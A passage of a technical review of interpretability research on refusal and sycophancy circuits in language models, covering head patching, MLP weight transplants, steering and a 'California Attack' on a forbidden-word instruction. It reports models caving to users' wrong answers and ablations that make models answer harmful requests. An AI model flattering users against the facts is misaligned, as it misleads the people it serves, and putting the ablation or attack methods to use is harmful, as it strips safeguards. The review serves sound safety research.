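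The evidence for an increase in late layers is weaker. Weng and colleagues gave the tuned models a chat template and measured just before the answer, but they measured the base models at the last token of the input, so the difference could reflect the template as well as the training. In a control with six pairs, they gave both versions the same plain text and measured at the same token. MLP writing was still stronger after post-training in all six pairs, but the share from the last quarter of layers rose in only two. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 25% to 23%. Post-training evidently strengthens MLP writing, but how much of that writing is concentrated near the output seems to depend heavily on the template.

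### Do the heads act through the MLP layers?

Probes and word scores cannot show that the two steps are connected. To test the connection, Weng and colleagues patched the heads' outputs from a harmful request into a run with a matched harmless request, at several middle layers. This moved the final refusal score about a quarter of the way to its value for harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B, and about 60% of the way in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B. They then repeated the patch while holding a few later MLP layers at their original outputs, which should shrink the shift if the heads act through those layers.

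These are the results without a reasoning phase:

| Model | Harmless requests refused, of 100 | With the heads patched | With later MLP layers also restored | Share of the score shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 | 65% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 | 19% |

This is good evidence for a route from heads to MLP layers in the first three models, because restoring the MLP layers also reversed most of the change in the generated replies. Restoring later heads instead had much less effect. On separate test prompts, restoring MLP layers removed 27–83% of the shift, while restoring the heads in the same layers removed at most 19% and sometimes increased it.

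The exact choice of MLP layers matters less. Restoring randomly chosen later MLP layers removed 30–84% of the shift, and in Gemma it removed almost as much as restoring the selected layers. The writing is therefore spread over many layers. The account fits some models poorly, as patching the heads did not change the number of refusals in Qwen3.5-9B. Patching also had little effect in any of the models when they reasoned before answering.

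The two measurements also help explain mistaken refusals. In three models, harmless requests that the model refused had higher recognition scores than those it answered, and usually higher writing scores too. Their recognition scores were still lower than those of typical harmful requests. Weng and colleagues used both scores to decide whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both to a request. They tested this on requests that models had previously mishandled and on ordinary harmless ones. The average error rate was 30% with both scores, 35% with the writing score alone and 38% with the recognition score alone, so the two scores carry partly different information.

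### A gate head and its amplifiers

Analysing whole layers does not identify individual heads. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for heads that turn recognition into refusal in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. The prompts were harmful requests and questions about topics censored in China, each paired with a similar but innocuous prompt.

In Frank's account, a "gate" head around the middle of the model responds to the sensitive content and starts the refusal, and later "amplifier" heads strengthen the refusal signal. In Qwen3-8B, the gate is in layer 17 of 36, just after the layers where the sensitive topic becomes readable. It attends to the sensitive word, or to punctuation if the prompt is innocuous. The amplifiers mostly attend to formatting tokens, which suggests that they read a signal the model has already computed.

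The gate head is easy to miss with direct logit attribution, which ranked it 149th of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads with 24 prompt pairs and 292nd with 120. We would expect this of a head that acts through later components.

Frank found it by patching. For each pair, the model first answered the innocuous prompt. Frank then measured how much less probable the same answer was after the sensitive prompt, and swapped one head's output between the two runs to see how much of this gap it accounted for:

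| Model | Layer of the gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by removing the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when Frank patches the head's output from the innocuous run into the sensitive one. Sufficiency is the share that appears when the output is patched from the sensitive run into the innocuous one.

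The effects are real but small. In Qwen3-8B, none of 10,000 random reshufflings of the signs of the results produced a joint effect as large as the gate's. But the gate accounts for only about 1% of the gap, too little to call it a switch for the behaviour. Frank also tested only ten heads this way in Qwen3-8B, chosen with an earlier screen, so the gate is the best candidate among those ten, not among all 1,152 heads. Removing it weakened most of the later heads tested, which supports the proposed order, but those heads still contributed.

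The link to actual refusals is weaker still. Frank intervened on different groups of heads in Phi-4-mini, and people judged the model's replies to harmful requests. The unchanged model refused all 33 requests. It refused 32 when Frank intervened on the gate alone, and 30 with a group of five heads in the gate's layer. It refused only 8 with ten heads spread over several layers, but 14 with a larger group of 26. The comparison did not include ten random heads, so general damage to the model may explain part of the drop. In Gemma-2-2B, automatic scoring found 29 refusals out of 30 after intervention on all the selected groups, down from 30.

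Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of 120 political prompts, and 8 of those 9 were about Tiananmen. So for this model, the evidence is mostly a shift in probabilities towards refusal, which could also occur when the model gives an evasive or propagandistic answer.

Frank screened nine more models, with up to 72 billion weights, and found candidate heads with a necessity of 1.0–4.7%. These screens did not test whether later heads depend on the candidates. In four comparisons of a smaller and a larger model from the same generation, the strongest head had less effect in the larger model, so refusal may depend even less on individual heads as models grow.

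### Moving refusal between models

A refusal signal can be active in heads and MLP layers other than the ones that store it. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for the components that store it by copying weights from safety-trained models into related models that refuse less. In one pair, the model that refuses less is a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and the safety-trained model is RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of it with further safety training on about 15,000 examples. The other pair is Llama 3.1 8B and a fine-tuned version called saferlhf_ultra_sft.

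From each of three collections of harmful requests, they kept 30 that the safety-trained model refuses and the other model answers. They then counted refusals after copying either all the attention weights or all the MLP weights:

| Pair and collection | Attention weights | MLP weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 |
| DeepSeek, SGXSTest | 2 | 17 |
| DeepSeek, AdvBench | 10 | 27 |
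| Llama, TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 4 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 0 | 17 |

The MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights in every comparison. In a further test of only the DeepSeek pair, the model refused 61 of 100 new harmful requests with the MLP weights and 8 with the attention weights. The MLP weights also caused more mistaken refusals. On 100 harmless requests chosen because the safety-trained model refuses them, the model refused 33 with the MLP weights and 2 with the attention weights.

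The MLP layers' larger size may explain much of the difference. Judging by the DeepSeek model's dimensions, four of its MLP layers contain about as many weights as the heads in all 28 layers. When Zong and colleagues copied four MLP layers at a time in the 100-request check, they got between 4 and 13 refusals, depending on which four they copied. Copying all the heads gave 8. The MLP layers clearly hold more of the transferable refusal in total, but there is little evidence that they hold more per weight.

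For the Llama pair, it is also unclear whether the base model or the Instruct model received the weights. Zong and colleagues call the starting model "Llama-3.1-8B", the name of the base model, but say that the safety-trained model comes from the Instruct version. A hosting company's model page, Featherless' *saferlhf ultra sft* (2025), also lists the Instruct version as the source. If the base model received the weights, the transplant also carried over all of Meta's instruction tuning, and the refusals may come from that rather than from the later safety training. If the Instruct model received them, it already had safety training, and the 30 requests are ones that this training had failed to cover. The DeepSeek pair is therefore better evidence about safety training itself.

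### How strong is the case for layers 8 to 11?

Zong and colleagues divided the MLP layers into blocks of four and added blocks to the transplant one at a time, each time choosing the block that increased refusals the most. They ran this search once for each of the six combinations of pair and collection, and layers 8–11 came first every time.

In four searches, layers 8–11 led the next-best block by only one refusal out of 30. In the other two, they tied with other blocks, and the number of safe answers that weren't refusals broke the tie in their favour. The models also sampled their replies with some randomness, so any one of these results could easily have gone the other way. Still, if all blocks mattered equally, the same block would be unlikely to come first six times by chance. Layers 8–11 also came first in the 100-request check, with 13 refusals compared with 11 for layers 20–23.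 A modest advantage for layers 8–11 is plausible, but most of the transferable refusal must come from other MLP layers, since all the MLP layers together produced 61 refusals.

In five of the six searches, adding more blocks reduced refusals at some point. In the DeepSeek pair, for example, six blocks gave 24 refusals on TwinPrompt and all seven gave 19. In the larger check, adding the last block reduced refusals only from 64 to 61, so some of the bigger drops may be noise.

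### Why both heads and MLP layers seem responsible

Before these studies, some of the best-known evidence suggested that refusals depend on attention heads. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, studied two 2023 models tuned from Llama 2 7B. For each harmful request, they chose one head and disrupted what it attends to. This raised the share of requests answered from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna.

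In Llama-2-7b-chat, disrupting attention in small groups of heads chosen for a whole collection of requests raised the share of requests answered by 63–68 percentage points on average. Reducing what the heads add to the residual stream raised it by at most 2. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the heads matter because they extract information about harm. But a head with disrupted attention still adds a vector to the residual stream, so part of the damage could come from that abnormal vector rather than from the loss of a necessary signal.

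Another of their experiments helps reconcile the findings on heads with those on MLP layers. They put the base model's attention weights back into the tuned model, left everything else unchanged, and found that the model remained almost as safe as before. This agrees with the reverse experiment by Zong and colleagues, who used different models and found that transplanting tuned attention weights into a model that didn't refuse produced little refusal.

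Heads can therefore contribute to refusal even if safety training hardly changed them. They supply information about the request, much as they did in the base model, and the tuned MLP layers use it to promote a refusal. This also explains why Zhou and colleagues found many of the same safety heads in Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna, which were tuned differently from the same base model.

One disagreement remains, about the tuned model Qwen3-8B. Frank attributes only about 23% of the direct contribution to refusal to MLP layers, whereas Weng and colleagues usually find that MLP layers contribute much more than the heads. The studies used different prompts, and Frank's MLP share was higher for prompts on a single topic than for the varied set that gave 23%. Frank also compares refusal words with the first word of the answer to the matched prompt, while Weng and colleagues compare them with a list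 of compliance words. The relative contributions of heads and MLP layers in this model depend on how researchers define a refusal. In Weng and colleagues' own tests, Qwen3-8B was the only model in which a different word list put the heads slightly ahead.

### Why the layers differ between methods

The methods also point to different depths, even within versions of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | What it measures | Layers (0–31) |
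|---|---|---|
| MLP writing, with the chat template | Where refusal words gain on compliance words | Mainly the last quarter |
| MLP writing, with plain text | The same, without the template | Strongest in layer 18 |
| Copying MLP weights | Which tuned weights produce refusals in another model | 8–11 first |
| EAP-IG on MLP output channels | Which channels affect a refusal score in the tuned model | 1–6 and 31 |

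The last row comes from *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses the channels to decide which weights to edit.

Weng and colleagues' score favours late layers because it reads the residual stream as if the model were about to produce a word. A middle layer may add a signal that later layers turn into "I can't", but the score counts that signal only once it favours refusal words. Copying weights tends to favour earlier layers, because a late MLP layer can do little if earlier layers don't supply the signal it learned to use, while a middle layer can influence everything after it. The two results are therefore compatible, since tuned middle layers could start a change that becomes visible as words near the output.

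EAP-IG measures how much a channel's output affects the final score, whether or not safety training changed the channel. Early layers can matter because all later processing depends on them, and the last layer because it directly affects the next word. The EAP-IG result is compatible with the transplant results, but it shows that layers 8–11 are not "the refusal layers" in any general sense.

The results also vary with the choice of prompts. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) searched for safety-related weights with ten datasets and found only low to moderate overlap between the results. The overlap fell further after the search excluded weights that also matter for harmless requests. Models also refuse when they lack knowledge, and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares these refusals with refusals of harmful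 requests. It scans for MLP layers that affect one kind more than the other. Such a scan finds the layers that most influence a chosen refusal direction, but not necessarily the full circuit.

### Heads that suppress refusal

Some heads appear to make refusal less likely. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They trained a probe to predict refusal from the last layer's vector at the end of a prompt or reply, then applied it throughout the reasoning.

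In several models with poor safety, including two that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the probe's refusal score stayed high during most of the reasoning and then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning and are the same in every reply. Safer models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

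Applying the probe to each head's separate output at the point of the drop showed that a small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the score. Switching off about 3% of the heads reduced the share of harmful answers to below 10%. Without any intervention, the two distilled models gave harmful answers to 31–32% of requests in one standard test.

Yin and colleagues interpret the high score as an intention to refuse, which these heads then suppress. But they trained the probe on refusals that all came from harmful requests and on normal answers from ordinary conversations, so it may detect harmfulness instead. That would fit Weng and colleagues' results for six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, in which harmfulness remained readable throughout the reasoning while the MLP layers wrote only weakly towards refusal. This writing became strong only just before the answer (median 16.8), and was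 almost as strong there with reasoning switched off (13.9). On this account, the distilled models represent the request as harmful while reasoning but have not yet begun to produce a refusal.

The ablation is better evidence than the probe because it changed the models' answers. But the measure counts only harmful answers, so a garbled reply would count as safe, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that removing many heads can garble the text. They also note that other components may compensate for missing heads, and they did not examine the MLP layers, which do most of the writing towards refusal in Weng and colleagues' models.

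## Which components make a model accept a user's wrong answer?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or validate their views at the expense of accuracy. Researchers looking for its components mostly study one measurable form. A model answers a question correctly, then gets the same question with a hint towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", and switches to B. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, call the hint a cue and the switch caving. They use two measures:

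```
caving rate    = switches to the cued option / questions answered correctly without the cue
susceptibility = P(cued option, with cue) − P(cued option, without cue)
```

If a model answers 80 questions correctly and a cue makes it switch to the cued option on 20 of them, its caving rate is 25%. Susceptibility also measures smaller shifts, such as when a cue raises the probability of the cued option from 0.1 to 0.4 but the model still gives the right answer.

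The work on why models accept a user's wrong answer points to attention heads, and most of these heads already respond to cues in the base model. For refusal, by contrast, post-training mostly changed what the MLP layers write.

### Four kinds of cue and eight heads

Gupta and colleagues studied four kinds of cue: an answer suggested by the user, an invented earlier reply in which the model seems to have picked a wrong option, a fact that concerns a wrong option but has no bearing on the question, and an earlier copy of the same question with a wrong label. Tuned models followed these cues at rates from 4% to 98%.

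To find the heads involved, they patched each head at the last token, using the prompt without the cue, and counted how many answers returned to the correct option. They then patched the highest-ranked heads together on switches they had mostly not used for the ranking:

| Model | Switches reversed by the top 8 heads | By the top 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% | 96% |
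| Gemma 2 9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 44% | 58% |

Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8% of the switches in the first three models. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the effect is spread over many more heads. To test whether the cue types share heads, Gupta and colleagues also chose eight heads using three of the cue types and tried them on the fourth. These heads reversed 60–98% of the switches in Llama and Gemma 2 9B.

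A head is called a reader if it most often attends to the letter of the cued option, and a writer if patching it reverses many switches although its strongest attention usually falls elsewhere. The names suggest that readers pick up the cue and pass it to writers, but the evidence for this is weak. The cued letter also appears in the list of options, so a head may attend to it because the model is about to choose it. In Llama, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, eight of the nine readers reverse almost no switches when patched alone.

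Gupta and colleagues tested the route from readers to writers only in Gemma 2 2B. Patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 switches, but only 1 when they fixed the outputs of three writers at their values from the cued prompt. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 switches, but only 3 with the writers fixed. The writers therefore pass on the effects of many heads in those layers, not just those of the readers.

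### Do these heads carry the opinion or the answer?

Patching a late head may only copy in a finished answer, which would make all four cues appear to share a mechanism. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by swapping the letters of the correct option and a wrong one, which changes the correct letter without any user stating an opinion. Heads that matter in this control select answers in general, while heads that matter only when the user gives an opinion probably carry the opinion.

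In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the user's opinion begins to affect the last token around layer 12, before answer selection starts at layer 17. When Chen, Ying and colleagues restored four of the earlier heads on questions where the model had always given in to the user, it gave in on only 13.5% of them. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion is spread over more heads.

The early heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred option rather than the answer itself. When Chen, Ying and colleagues copied an early head's output into an unrelated question, the wrong answer from the first question became only slightly more probable. The increase was about a fifth as large as when they copied output from the heads that select answers.

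Head 24 of layer 17, the main writer that Gupta and colleagues found in Llama, is at the depth where answer selection begins. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) identified the head with the same index in the older Llama 3 model in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, which used persuasive passages instead of short cues. They found that this head copies whichever option it attends to, and that persuasion changes where it attends. In their tests, MLP layers had much less effect than the main heads.

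Part of the overlap between cue types therefore probably comes from a shared final step, choosing a letter. This step is unlikely to explain all of the overlap, since two of the other Llama writers are in layer 15, before answer selection starts.

### Why comparisons in chat format mislead

The evidence on whether training creates this behaviour depends heavily on how researchers format the prompts. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave base and tuned models identical prompts. The Llama 3.1 8B base model switched answers 11 times, while the tuned version switched about 5,950 times. They concluded that post-training largely shapes the susceptibility.

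*Many Biases, One Circuit* shows why such counts can mislead. An answer counts as a switch only if the model was right without the cue. Most base models rarely answer correctly in a chat template, so they have few correct answers to abandon. Both versions can read plain text, which allows a better comparison. These are caving rates on questions that both versions answered correctly without the cue:

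| Model | Plain text, base → tuned | Chat format, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 70% → 62% | 0% → 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71% → 25% | 2% → 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% → 58% | 0% → 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% → 19% | 46% → 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 25% → 8% | 20% → 15% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33% → 43% | 19% → 77% |

In chat format, tuning seems to make Llama and both Gemma models cave to a user's wrong answer, but in plain text their base models already cave on 70–75% of the questions. Only OLMo 2 caves more after tuning in both formats. Its increase in plain text is not statistically significant when Gupta and colleagues score generated answers instead of letter probabilities.

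Plain-text prompts show what base models can already do, but people rarely use tuned models with such prompts. The lower rates of accepting wrong answers after tuning therefore do not mean that users of the chat versions see this behaviour less often.

### Copying the heads' weights

Gupta and colleagues tested whether tuning had changed the heads themselves by copying the base model's query and output weights for three reader heads and three writer heads into tuned models. If changes to these weights had made the tuned models accept wrong answers, the copy should make them do so less often. The SFT version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, accepted the user's wrong answer on 80% of the test prompts before the copy and 81–82% after it. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate went from 100% to 95–99%.

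In a positive control, copying the first 12 layers of the SFT model into the base model raised caving in chat format from 21% to 90%, and correct answers without a cue from 3% to 72%. Copying only the MLPs of the first two layers raised caving to 57%. These early layers may mainly help the model use the chat format.

The copy shows that the difference between the two versions does not come from these heads' query and output weights, but the heads may still receive different inputs from other layers. Chen, Ying and colleagues found that seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in the Llama base and tuned models, but the tuned model's ten had more than twice as much effect in that model as in the base model. They used plain text for the base model and a chat template for the tuned one, so the template may account for some of this increase.

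### Two hundred ordinary examples

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues. In chat format, the resulting models gave the cued answer on 86–94% of the test prompts. The full SFT model, trained on 939,000 examples, did so on 80%. Even models fine-tuned on 200 coding examples gave the cued answer on 81–91%.

Eight heads already found in Meta's tuned Llama reversed 54–73% of the switches after ordinary examples and 37–58% after coding examples. The new behaviour therefore depends largely on existing heads.

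These caving figures count every cued answer, including those to questions the model would have got wrong anyway. Without a cue, the models with 200 examples answered 48–54% of the questions correctly, compared with 73% for the full SFT model. The result is still good evidence that training can produce caving in chat format without rewarding agreement. A model that learns to answer in this format can keep responding to cues as it did before.

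Dialogue in the prompt has a similar but weaker effect. Gupta and colleagues put eight unrelated texts before each question, either as chat turns or without chat roles. Of the 41 items that the base model answered correctly in both conditions, it then accepted the user's wrong answer on 19 with the chat turns and on none without the roles. The 41 items come from only 11 distinct questions, and the result was weaker in Gemma 2 2B.

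### What changes in the last stage of training?

Gupta and colleagues then compared DPO checkpoints with the RL checkpoints trained from them, in two sizes of Tulu 3 and three of OLMo 2. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the rises were significant after correction for multiple tests. They ranged from 0.009 to 0.116. The exception was Tulu 3 70B, where RL changed the weights only 1/45 as much as in the 8B model, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of RL in large models.

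The training recipe as a whole can matter more than the RL stage. Meta's tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B is 0.15–0.16 less susceptible than Tulu 3 after RL, though both start from the same base model. Preference training can also pass on sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained models in the OLMo 3 pipeline on neutral preference data from different pairs of teacher models. The relative sycophancy of the two teachers strongly predicted how sycophantic the trained model became.

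To locate the change from RL, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between checkpoints. They ran the DPO model with the attention weights that the RL model produces on the same prompt, in the six layers just below the first reader, and then did the reverse. Everything else stayed the same. They measured how far the swap moved susceptibility towards the other checkpoint, the donor:

```
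M = (swapped − own) / (donor − own)
```

If the DPO model has a susceptibility of 0.40, the RL model 0.46 and the swapped DPO model 0.44, then M is 0.04 / 0.06, or about 0.67. For suggested answers, the swap gave M values of 0.72 and 0.73 in Tulu 3 8B and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo 2 7B. It did not turn correct answers into wrong ones on questions without a cue.

Changing where these layers attend is therefore enough to produce most of the difference. RL may have caused this change without altering these layers' own weights, since earlier layers also affect where they attend.

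Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that the six layers must move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set. Tulu failed this test because random sets that included layer 17, which contains the main writer, moved 63–74%, as much as the chosen layers. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets per model that avoided all the suspected layers, and none reached 30%. This supports a special role for the middle of the network, but they had noticed layer 17's importance on the same questions. In a first test on other cue types, one random control in Tulu also reached 47%, above the preset limit of 30%.

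The readers again did poorly when Gupta and colleagues scaled the readers' attention to the cue to match the other checkpoint's. Tulu's susceptibility did not move towards that checkpoint's, and OLMo's moved less than halfway.

### Free answers and "Are you sure?"

The heads matter much less when the model writes an answer instead of choosing a letter. On open trivia questions, patching the circuit reversed 15.6% of the switches in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 1.3–7.1% for random sets. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 4 of 56, one more than the best random set. Patching the writers alone reversed 10.

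Chen, Ying and colleagues report that Llama's opinion heads generalise better than the heads Gupta and colleagues found. Eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same for trivia and multiple-choice questions. The two results are compatible, because the ranking of heads can stay the same while their combined effect shrinks. Chen, Ying and colleagues also selected heads that carry the user's opinion, whereas some of Gupta and colleagues' heads probably specialise in choosing answer letters.

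A user can also object without proposing an answer. When the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten strongest early heads were the same as for a stated opinion. Several of the other six encoded the model's original correct answer, and Chen, Ying and colleagues suggest that these heads suppress it. Gupta and colleagues also found a partial overlap. Their heads reversed 75% of the retractions that followed such objections in Gemma 2 2B but only 44% in Llama, below their preset threshold of 50%.

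### What probes and steering can show

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied how Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B retract answers when a user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained probes to distinguish dialogues in which the model gave in from those in which it did not. In Gemma, the best probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate, and the best on an MLP layer was 97.3% accurate. Probes on individual attention heads were highly accurate for only a few heads, mostly in middle layers.

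These probes may partly detect wording. In Genadi and colleagues' example, the model writes "You are absolutely correct to question me!" before it gives in, and a probe could detect that phrase without detecting the decision to give in.

Their steering test is more informative. They moved activations away from each probe's direction and measured how often a correct first answer became wrong:

| Change | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
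|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction, MLP layers | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the attention heads reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, although in Llama steering them in a random direction produced about a third of the same reduction. The accuracy of first answers hardly changed. On two other question sets, the benefit ranged from 0.9 to 7.6 percentage points. The MLP probes were accurate, but steering along their directions did no better in Llama than steering the heads in a random direction, and it made Gemma slightly worse.

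Steering these heads can change the behaviour, but this does not show that they cause retractions in normal use, since steering can work through a component that the model does not normally rely on. Patching is better evidence of their normal role because it uses the model's own outputs.

Some heads have the opposite effect and evidently help the model resist a false claim. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for heads whose outputs differ between true and false statements and, separately, for heads whose outputs differ between users' correct and incorrect opinions. In 12 models, the two lists of top heads overlapped by 40–87%. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging facts went from 69% to 70%.

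Chen, Ying and colleagues point out that comparing correct with incorrect user opinions probably identifies heads that track truthfulness rather than heads that track the opinion. Both findings can therefore be true, with some heads carrying the user's view and others carrying a signal that it is wrong. That signal can survive training against sycophancy. After Pandey used DPO to reduce sycophancy in Mistral 7B from 28% to 2%, a probe trained on sycophancy still detected false statements about as well as before.

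### Do targeted changes keep other abilities intact?

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, tried to fix sycophancy by training only the attention heads responsible for it. They used path patching to find heads that favour "Apologies" over "Yes, I'm sure" after a user's challenge. Ablating the top heads in Llama-2-13B-chat reduced apologies from 100% to 18%, but accuracy after the challenge rose only from 30% to 44%. They had searched for heads that affect apologising, which is only part of sycophancy.

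Their method, pinpoint tuning, then trained the top 64 heads on dialogues in which the assistant keeps correct answers and corrects wrong ones. They compared it with training all the weights, and with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights throughout the network:

| Llama-2-13B-chat | Correct answers kept after a challenge | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.9% | 33.9% | 23.2% |
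| All weights trained | 84.1% | 25.3% | 18.3% |
| Top 64 heads trained | 86.7% | 35.5% | 20.7% |
| 64 random heads trained | 74.1% | – | – |
| LoRA | 79.7% | 37.9% | – |

Pinpoint tuning reduced sycophancy as well as full training did and preserved mathematics better, with a small loss in coding ability. Tuning randomly chosen heads achieved most of the same improvement, so much of it evidently came from the training examples, though finding the right heads helped. LoRA also preserved mathematics without any search for heads, so preserving that ability does not depend on selecting the right components. The reduction in sycophancy barely extended to questions of opinion, where agreement with the user fell from 83.5% to 81.3%.

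Tuning a head also gives weaker evidence about causes than ablating it. Training can give the head a new role, so changing the behaviour this way does not prove that the head produced it before tuning.

Tests of side effects should also include users who are right. Chen, Ying and colleagues found that ablating a single opinion head raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points when the user gave a wrong opinion and lowered it by at most 6 points when the user gave none, but neither figure covers correct opinions. Gupta and colleagues tested both wrong and correct suggestions. Reducing attention to the cue to a tenth throughout Gemma 2 2B removed 75% of the caving added by a wrong suggestion, but also 76% of the accuracy added by a correct one. In a smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 85% and 60%.

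## How do many components produce one behaviour together?

A single attention head rarely has much effect on whether a model refuses a request or agrees with a user, so researchers usually intervene on several at once. Such an experiment can show that the heads matter as a group without showing how their effects combine. Each head might add a small effect of its own, some might be able to replace others, or they might have an effect only when they act together.

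*Forbidden Facts* (2023) was an early attempt to analyse a group of components that produce one behaviour together. Wang and colleagues forbade Llama-2-7B-chat to say a certain word, and found that 35 of the model's 1,057 components were enough to suppress that word when it was the right answer.

### Thirty-five components for one forbidden word

To rank the components, Wang and colleagues swapped them one at a time from a run that forbids the right answer into the final sum of a run that forbids an irrelevant word. They measured the change in the log-odds of the right answer:

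```
log-odds(p)   = log( p / (1 − p) )
importance(c) = average of [ log-odds(right answer, c swapped in) − log-odds(right answer) ]
```

The components with the most negative values rank highest. The values are in log-odds because the effects of independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. Forbidding the right answer lowers its odds more than a thousandfold, a drop of about 6.9 in log-odds. If the 35 components shared this drop equally, each would lower the odds by about 18%. The number of components hardly depends on model size, with 36 in the 13-billion-weight version and 34 in the 70-billion-weight one.

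More than 35 components contribute to the suppression, even though swapping in the top 35 has the same effect as swapping in all 1,057. The other 1,022 must therefore roughly cancel out. The lowest-ranked of these work against the instruction by raising the forbidden answer's score, so some of the others must also suppress it.

The 28 heads among the 35 have some features in common. The top ten place an average of 19.6% of their attention on the forbidden word, compared with 0.9% for the remaining heads, and their value and output matrices tend to lower the score of whatever token they attend to. But the heads vary a lot. The most important one, head 9 of layer 18, places 57% of its attention on the forbidden word, while the twelfth on the list places 0.04% there. One head outside the 35 attends to the word more than the twelfth head and more strongly suppresses whatever it attends to. Attention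 patterns and weights therefore would not have been enough to identify the group.

The suppressing heads also attend more to the forbidden word when it is the right answer, so at least some of them must use what the model has computed about the answer as well as the instruction. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain how even one of these heads comes to attend to the word.

Some of the suppressing heads attend to the wrong words. Head 29 of layer 27, for example, tends to attend to "California" even when a different word is forbidden. The California Attack exploits this error. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, the model completed "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" correctly with a probability of 96.3%. Changing the opening of the system prompt from "You are an obedient assistant" to "You are an obedient assistant from California" lowered the probability of "California"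 to 17.7% and made "San Francisco" the top answer. Restoring the output of just the top suppressing head raised "California" to 37.3% and made it the top answer again.

Wang and colleagues point out that a few lines of code could block a forbidden word, yet the model uses a varied collection of unreliable heuristics. If this is typical, they argue, it may be extremely difficult to understand advanced models or guarantee how they will behave. They add that the outlook could be better, because more capable models might have cleaner mechanisms, and heads and MLP layers might be the wrong units to study. They found no similar attack on the 70-billion-weight model, but that model was harder to experiment on.

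A reader of their online write-up objected that the attack supports the opposite conclusion, because the researchers had studied what the heads attend to and correctly predicted from this that a stray word would mislead the model. The researchers replied that it depends on what counts as understanding. Their analysis predicted one surprising behaviour, but the attack works only on some prompts, and they doubted that a hundred pages would be enough to explain which ones. Both points are fair, because the attack confirmed a prediction about what a few heads do but doesn't show how all 35 combine.

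### When the joint effect differs from the sum

To study how two components combine, researchers can compare their joint effect with their separate effects:

```
interaction(A, B) = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)
```

If the components simply add up, the interaction is zero. Other values are easy to misread, because the sign depends on the experiment. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses two imaginary circuits to show why. In one, the behaviour occurs if either A or B is active. In the other, it occurs only if both are. The behaviour scores 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. Ablation starts with both components active and measures the loss, while restoration starts with both inactive and measures the gain:

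| Circuit and experiment | A alone | B alone | A and B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough, ablation | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Either is enough, restoration | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both are needed, ablation | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both are needed, restoration | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

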